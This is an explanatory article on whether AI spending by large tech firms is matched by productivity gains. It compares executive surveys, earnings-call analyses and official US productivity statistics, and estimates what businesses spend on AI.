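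According to the slides, the US government has a stake in the hyperscalers' $650 billion bet on AI because its debt is sustainable only if productivity rises sharply.

One slide shows OpenAI paying Nvidia $100 billion for chips and Nvidia investing $100 billion in OpenAI. The payment raises Nvidia's profits and the investment raises OpenAI's valuation, so both companies look stronger without any outside customer having paid for AI. This is a small-scale version of Slok's complaint in August that investors were funding the boom's profits. The circular arrangement can benefit both companies if customers eventually arrive, but until then neither the profits nor the valuation is good evidence that they will.

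Bloom's own part of the webinar was more hopeful. Forecasts of AI's effect on growth ranged from the 10–20% a year predicted by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to the economist Daron Acemoglu's 0.5% in total over a decade. Bloom argued that, with experts disagreeing so widely, managers' expectations "may be our best available data". In the US, 91% of firms had seen no effect on productivity so far, but only 39% expected none over the next three years. He called such a forecast striking for an economy whose productivity had been growing by around 1% a year.

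Bloom, one of the economists who ran the survey, said at the San Francisco Fed in March that the results had made him more optimistic about AI. He had long argued that new ideas were getting harder to find, and he noted that computers, the internet, mobile phones and cloud computing had not reversed the long decline in US productivity growth. He now gave AI about a 50% chance of doing so. Bloom was focusing on the next three years, whereas the news reports that used the survey as evidence of disappointment concentrated on the past three.

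Bloom also said he didn't think the data was "hugely reliable", but he couldn't think of a better way to get it. Among 6,000 answers, executives' individual mistakes will largely cancel out, but mistakes they all share will not. For a ten-year forecast, he would rather ask technologists than executives. Over three years, he thought the main constraint would be obstacles inside organisations, such as security rules and fear of bad publicity. For example, Stanford's economics department gets about 700 PhD applications, with thousands of reference letters. Bloom thinks AI would be ideal for comparing them, but the university doesn't allow it because it fears bad coverage in the New York Times.

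### The forecast gain compared with capital spending

The executives' forecasts allow a rough check on the size of the bet. They expect AI to raise output by 0.8% over three years. Taking US GDP as a round $31 trillion a year, this comes to

0.008 × $31 trillion = $248 billion a year.

The four hyperscalers planned to spend about $650 billion in 2026, or 2.6 times as much. For a 0.8% gain to equal $650 billion, the economy would have to produce about $81 trillion a year. Fortune reported that by August Goldman Sachs was projecting more than $1 trillion of AI investment for 2026, which would widen the gap.

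The $650 billion is an outlay for one year, whereas the $248 billion gain, if it lasts, recurs every year, so the hyperscalers will not necessarily lose the difference. If the equipment lasts five years and investors require a return of 8% a year, the companies would need to earn about $163 billion a year after running costs to recover the 2026 outlay, which is less than the annual gain.

The hyperscalers will keep building after 2026, though. If they spend $650 billion every year, by the fifth year they will have five outlays to recover at once and will need about $814 billion a year. Long-lasting equipment makes a single year's spending look affordable, but it helps much less when the spending continues.

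The companies also sell worldwide. Global output is more than $100 trillion a year, and 0.8% of that is at least $800 billion, close to the $814 billion they would need. But applying the same percentage to the whole world is generous, because the survey covers only four rich countries, and even among these, German and Australian firms expect far less from AI than American firms do.

Sellers also keep only part of what their customers gain, and competition may make that part small. If sellers received a quarter of an $800 billion gain, the $200 billion would cover one year's capital spending but not five. The hyperscalers would also have to share that revenue with AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and pay for electricity and staff.

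Other simplifications make the gain look too small. Counting only output leaves out the wages that firms save by employing fewer people. US executives expect output to rise by about 1.1% and employment to fall by 1.2%. For the US, that is worth around $329 billion a year in extra output and, if wages are half of output, $184 billion in saved wages. The total of $513 billion a year is twice the first estimate. The forecast also stops after three years and leaves out any gains to consumers.

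The same survey can make the spending look reckless or reasonable, depending on these choices. A more direct test would be how much firms pay for AI, but Bloom said in March that hardly any figures existed. The US panel has included a question about it since 2026.

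## Other measurements of AI's effect on productivity

While Yotzov and colleagues were collecting their answers, Baslandze and colleagues surveyed nearly 750 US finance chiefs, who on average reported that AI had raised labour productivity by 1.8% in 2025 and expected a gain of 3.0% in 2026. US executives in Yotzov and colleagues' larger survey put the gain so far at 0.24% over three years, or about 0.08% a year. At face value, the finance chiefs' yearly gain is more than 20 times as large.

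### Why the finance chiefs reported larger gains

| | Yotzov and colleagues (US panel) | Baslandze and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | About 1,100 | 748 |
| Dates | November 2025 | November 2025 to mid-January 2026 |
| Measure of productivity | Sales per employee | Output per worker |
| Period | Past three years | Past 12 months |
| Score for a small gain | 2.5% | 3% |
| Score for larger gains | 7.5% for anything above 5% | 7.5% for 5.1–10%, 15% for more |
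| Average gain so far | 0.24% | 1.8% |
| Expected gain | 2.25% over three years | 3.0% over one year |

Baslandze and colleagues drew 603 of their responses from The CFO Survey, a quarterly panel that Duke University runs with the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta. The rest came from Duke alumni and executives at companies with ties to Nasdaq or to Financial Executives International, a professional body. The median firm had 118 employees. The *Internet Appendix to “Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce”* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) gives a response rate of 24% among the panel's roughly 2,500 members, or 45% among those who had recently taken part.

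Executives who liked AI may have been more likely to respond, which is probably the sample's main weakness. But the firms don't seem unusually enthusiastic about AI. About 59% spent money on it in 2025, while 78% of the US firms in the larger survey used it, presumably including some that didn't pay for it.

The averaging doesn't explain much of the difference either. The 100 hypothetical firms from earlier averaged 0.28% using Yotzov and colleagues' scores, but would average between 0.32% and 0.39% using the finance chiefs' scores. Weighting the finance chiefs' firms to match the US economy lowers their average only from 1.8% to 1.7%.

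The surveys differ most in how many executives reported any gain. In the larger survey, 91% of US executives reported no effect. Among the finance chiefs, the median answer was also zero, but the 75th percentile was 3%, so between a quarter and half of them reported a gain.

The wording probably accounts for much of this, since finishing the same work faster can count as higher output per worker without raising sales per employee. The finance chiefs also estimated AI's effects on their firm's revenue and employment, which gives a measure much closer to sales per employee:

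implied productivity gain = AI's effect on revenue − AI's effect on employment

For example, a firm that credits AI with 1% more revenue and 0.5% fewer staff has an implied gain of 1.5%. By this measure, the average gain in 2025 was 0.6%. The 1.8% average came from the same executives describing the same firms in the same year, so a difference in sample or period can't explain the gap. In their May revision, Baslandze and colleagues present the 0.6% figure first, then discuss the larger one.

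That still leaves a gap between 0.6% in one year and 0.24% in three. Chance is unlikely to explain it, because the 0.6% is based on 678 answers and should be accurate to within about 0.2 percentage points. The different periods make the gap harder to explain, since three years allow more time for gains than one. Perhaps executives remember recent gains better than older ones. The finance chiefs also saw revenue in a list of ten possible effects of AI, including faster decisions and happier customers, which may have encouraged them to find some benefit.

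Baslandze and colleagues suggest that efficiency gains take time to become revenue. In each of four broad sectors, the gain executives reported for 2025 roughly equals the revenue-based gain they expected for 2026. This would fit the J-curve, but the 2026 figures are forecasts, and the match is a coincidence if finance chiefs are just optimistic about next year's sales.

A rough calculation shows how AI can save workers time without raising sales. US employees told Yotzov and colleagues that they used AI for about 1.8 hours a week. If the same work would have taken 2.4 hours without AI, they saved 0.6 hours in a 40-hour week, or 1.5%, which is close to the finance chiefs' figure for output per worker. Sales rise by 1.5% only if staff use the saved time to make or sell more and customers want to buy the extra output.

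Experiments on single tasks usually measure time saved or work completed, not sales. Yotzov and colleagues cite several that found large gains, such as in customer support and writing. Alex Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, adds that researchers often tell participants to use the tool and train them to use it well. Ordinary workers may get neither. Experiments can therefore find large gains even though both surveys found small ones.

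The surveys produced very similar estimates of job losses. The finance chiefs' answers imply about 502,000 fewer US jobs in 2026 because of AI, just under 0.4% of the workforce. US executives in the larger survey expected a cut of 1.2% over three years, or about 0.4% a year.

Yotzov and colleagues planned to repeat their survey between May and July 2026, adding Canada, Mexico, South Africa and South Korea. No combined results from that round appear to be public yet. The UK panel's newer estimate of around 0.5% is closer to the finance chiefs' 0.6%, but it still covers three years instead of one.

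### What companies tell investors

Economists at the St. Louis Fed searched transcripts of earnings calls, where executives of listed companies discuss results and plans with investors every quarter, for sentences about productivity. They searched about 490,000 transcripts from 5,198 US companies, covering 2000 to 2025, and used a language model to identify the productivity sentences that were about AI. IT Brew's *Executives are increasingly talking up AI productivity on earnings calls* reports that these rose from 1.5% of the productivity sentences in the last quarter of 2022 to 15.6% three years later.

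According to *Fed study* (Lichtenberg, 2026), about 95% of the sentences on AI and productivity described gains that executives expected rather than gains they had already made. If that share also held in the last quarter of 2025, fewer than 1% of all sentences about productivity described a gain that AI had already produced.

The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* also found that 95% of the sentences about AI described productivity as rising, compared with 75% of the others. Almost none of the AI sentences described it as falling. Executives on earnings calls want to impress investors, so their optimism about the future is weak evidence. Their near-silence about past gains is more informative, because a company that had already gained a lot from AI would have good reason to mention it. The study counts sentences and can't measure how large any gain was. Earnings calls also tend to focus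 on the future, whatever the subject.

Serdar Ozkan, one of the economists, told Lichtenberg that falling prices might be hiding real productivity gains. Suppose a design agency uses AI to make twice as many adverts with the same staff, but competition halves the price of each. Revenue per employee stays the same, although customers get twice as much for their money. Finance chiefs who measure productivity by revenue would report no gain. Official statistics adjust for prices, but they would record the gain only if statisticians noticed that adverts had become cheaper.

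Jha, Qian and colleagues (2026) also use AI to read earnings calls in *Generative AI, Managerial Expectations, and Economic Activity*, but they do not study AI's effect on productivity. In the November 2025 version, they gave ChatGPT almost 150,000 transcripts from 2006 to 2023 and asked how each company expected optimism about the US economy to change over the next quarter. They scored the answers from −1 for a substantial decrease to 1 for a substantial increase, and averaged them across companies.

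The resulting score helped to predict economic growth. Adding it to a model with standard predictors, such as interest rates and recent growth, let the model explain four percentage points more of the variation in next quarter's GDP. ChatGPT's training data might have included how the economy turned out, so Jha and colleagues repeated the test after removing company names and dates. The score still helped to predict growth.

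This gives some reason to take executives' forecasts about AI seriously, but predicting whether the economy will improve next quarter is very different from predicting how much a new technology will raise output over three years. Managers have far more experience with upturns and downturns than with the arrival of technologies like AI. Jha and colleagues also found that forecasts from habitually pessimistic managers were especially informative, but hardly any executive on the St. Louis Fed's calls sounded pessimistic about AI and productivity.

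Mark Ma, who researches how technology changes business, compared companies' announcements with their financial results. In Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026), he describes a study of US public companies over five years. The study covers hundreds of announcements of AI investment and layoffs, thousands of financial reports, and millions of employee reviews on the website Glassdoor.

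Ma and his colleagues found no measurable link between managers' optimism about AI and their companies' productivity, but a strong link between productivity and how employees felt about AI. Employees' comments about AI were much more negative than their reviews in general. Companies that announced more AI investment also announced more AI-related job cuts. Ma concludes that layoffs make workers fear AI, and that this fear prevents the gains managers hoped for.

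That explanation is plausible, but employees may instead like AI because it already works well at their company. A successful company may also have both contented staff and high productivity for reasons unrelated to AI, and people who post reviews are not a random sample of staff. Ma's results more firmly support the narrower point that a manager's enthusiasm is a poor guide to whether a company is gaining from AI.

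Economists at the St. Louis Fed point out that companies that speak positively about AI have increased their investment.

### Official productivity figures

US productivity has grown faster since the pandemic than it did before. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* puts growth in output per hour at about 1.3% a year from 2013 to 2019 and 2.4% a year since 2022. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier, at the low end of the range for the past two years.

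Productivity growth picked up too early for AI alone to have caused it. Syverson (2026), in *Understanding AI and Productivity*, dates the pickup from mid-2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, when AI investment was still small relative to the economy. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a review of the evidence mostly completed in June, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and two colleagues (2026) conclude that AI's effect on national productivity appears small so far and that the pickup probably reflects earlier developments. AI may still have contributed since then, and the same economists think large and lasting effects are likely.

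Two regional Fed presidents, Susan Collins of Boston and Tom Barkin of Richmond, said something similar at a conference on 24 February, a week after the survey came out. They said AI was not driving the productivity surge but might add to productivity later, according to the Boston Fed (2026).

Output per hour reflects everything that changes how much people produce, so economists can't tell from it how much AI contributes. Productivity grows by 2.1% a year whether AI adds 0.1 percentage points and everything else adds 2.0, or AI adds 0.8 points and everything else adds 1.3. To distinguish between these cases, economists would need to know how fast productivity would have grown without AI, which no statistical agency can observe.

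Average productivity can rise even if no one becomes more productive. Suppose a café worker produces $40 of output an hour and an engineer produces $120, for an average of $80. If the café worker loses their job, the average rises to $120, although the engineer produces no more than before. Syverson thinks this effect contributed to the jump in measured productivity early in the pandemic, much of which later reversed.

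Comparing industries helps a little to isolate AI's effect. *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026) found that industries that had adopted more AI also had faster productivity growth. But a few industries accounted for most of the national gain, and AI adoption explained little of the change. The link across industries may also overstate AI's effect, since industries that were already growing quickly may also be quick to try new technology.

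The faster growth may not last. The St. Louis Fed's *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality* cites a staff estimate of a 25% chance that the US was in a period of high productivity growth in early 2026. The estimate comes from a statistical model that treats the economy as switching between fast and slow periods, either of which could include a run of good quarters.

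National figures can't isolate AI's effect, but they can cast doubt on very large estimates. The 3.0% gain that finance chiefs expected in 2026 is larger than the 2.1% rise in output per hour in the year to the third quarter. Even their weighted revenue-based forecast of 1.9% would leave only 0.2 points for all other sources of growth. The periods don't match exactly, but it is hard to believe that those other sources contributed so little.

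The finance chiefs could still have been right about their own companies. Suppose one insurer uses AI to find customers and takes 2% of its rival's business. Its revenue per employee rises, and its finance chief credits AI. The rival's revenue falls, but its finance chief reports no effect because the survey covers only a firm's own use of AI. The two answers average to a gain, even though the industry sells no more than before.

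Gains of this sort may be common. Baslandze and colleagues found larger revenue-based gains at companies that had invested in AI to improve products or reach customers, but no clear link between the gains and cutting labour costs. Better products can benefit the whole economy, but some of the extra sales probably come from competitors. The larger survey has the same problem, since it also asks executives about their own firms.

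All these methods suggest that AI's benefits to the firms using it have been small so far, and that executives expect most of them later, but estimates of the gain so far vary. Lichtenberg cites earlier St. Louis Fed research that estimated a 1.1% gain from generative AI between 2022 and late 2024. This is more than four times the gain US executives reported to Yotzov and colleagues, and it covers a shorter period. The evidence therefore supports a pessimistic reading of the past three years, but a gain of about 1% would be a respectable start for a technology this new.

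### What customers gain and what sellers earn

Companies that sell AI can earn a lot before their customers become more productive. Suppose a law firm pays $10,000 for an AI tool that turns out to save no work. National accounts treat the subscription as a business cost, so the law firm's contribution to GDP falls by $10,000 and the seller's rises by the same amount. National output doesn't change, so a productivity figure would show no benefit from AI.

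A small gain may be enough to keep a typical customer paying, though the law firm may not renew. The median firm in the finance chiefs' survey had revenue of $46 million and expected to spend $35,000 on AI in 2026. A 0.24% rise in sales, the gain that US executives reported in the larger survey, would bring such a firm about $110,000. If it kept a third of that after other costs, it would have about $37,000, just enough to cover its AI spending.

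Firms also planned to increase their AI spending quickly. The median firm spent only about $2,000 on AI in 2025, and the share of firms spending anything was due to rise from 59% to 85% in 2026, though some will have changed their plans. Revenue from business customers could still rise several times over while most of those customers continued to report no effect on productivity.

Whether this revenue can pay for the data centres depends on a few very large buyers. Median spending per employee was $357 at small firms and $258 at large ones. At about $300 for each of roughly 135 million private-sector employees, US businesses would spend around $40 billion a year. Under the earlier assumptions about equipment life and returns, the hyperscalers would need about $163 billion a year after running costs to recover their 2026 outlay alone.

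Using the mean instead of the median gives a very different estimate. Firms expected to spend a mean of $8.3 million each, or about $3,050 per employee, which would total roughly $410 billion. But a few very large budgets determine the mean, and its margin of error is about $11 million either way, which is larger than the mean itself. AI sellers also wouldn't receive all of the money, because large firms planned to spend about 31% of their AI budgets on developing their own systems, and much of that may go to their own staff.

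We can't tell from the survey whether total spending is closer to $40 billion or $400 billion. Neither figure includes spending by consumers or customers abroad. Sellers' accounts are a better source. Carollo and colleagues report that the revenue of companies making AI models has grown extremely fast, to a noticeable share of the software industry's output.

Prices matter as much as the number of customers. Slok had warned that competition was pushing the price of using AI models towards zero, but Carollo and colleagues found that software prices had risen, perhaps partly because companies were adding AI features. They also found that fewer than 6% of the US businesses in data from the payments company Ramp used platforms associated with open-source models, which are often much cheaper. But on services that let developers switch easily between models, open-source models' share of use had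 recently grown a lot. Carollo and colleagues think the developers on these services, who are heavy users, may be an early sign of what other customers will do.

In a July note that cites the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, the Federal Reserve (2026) says that financial markets react strongly to changes in the story about AI, while national data on output and jobs show only limited signs of a broad transformation.
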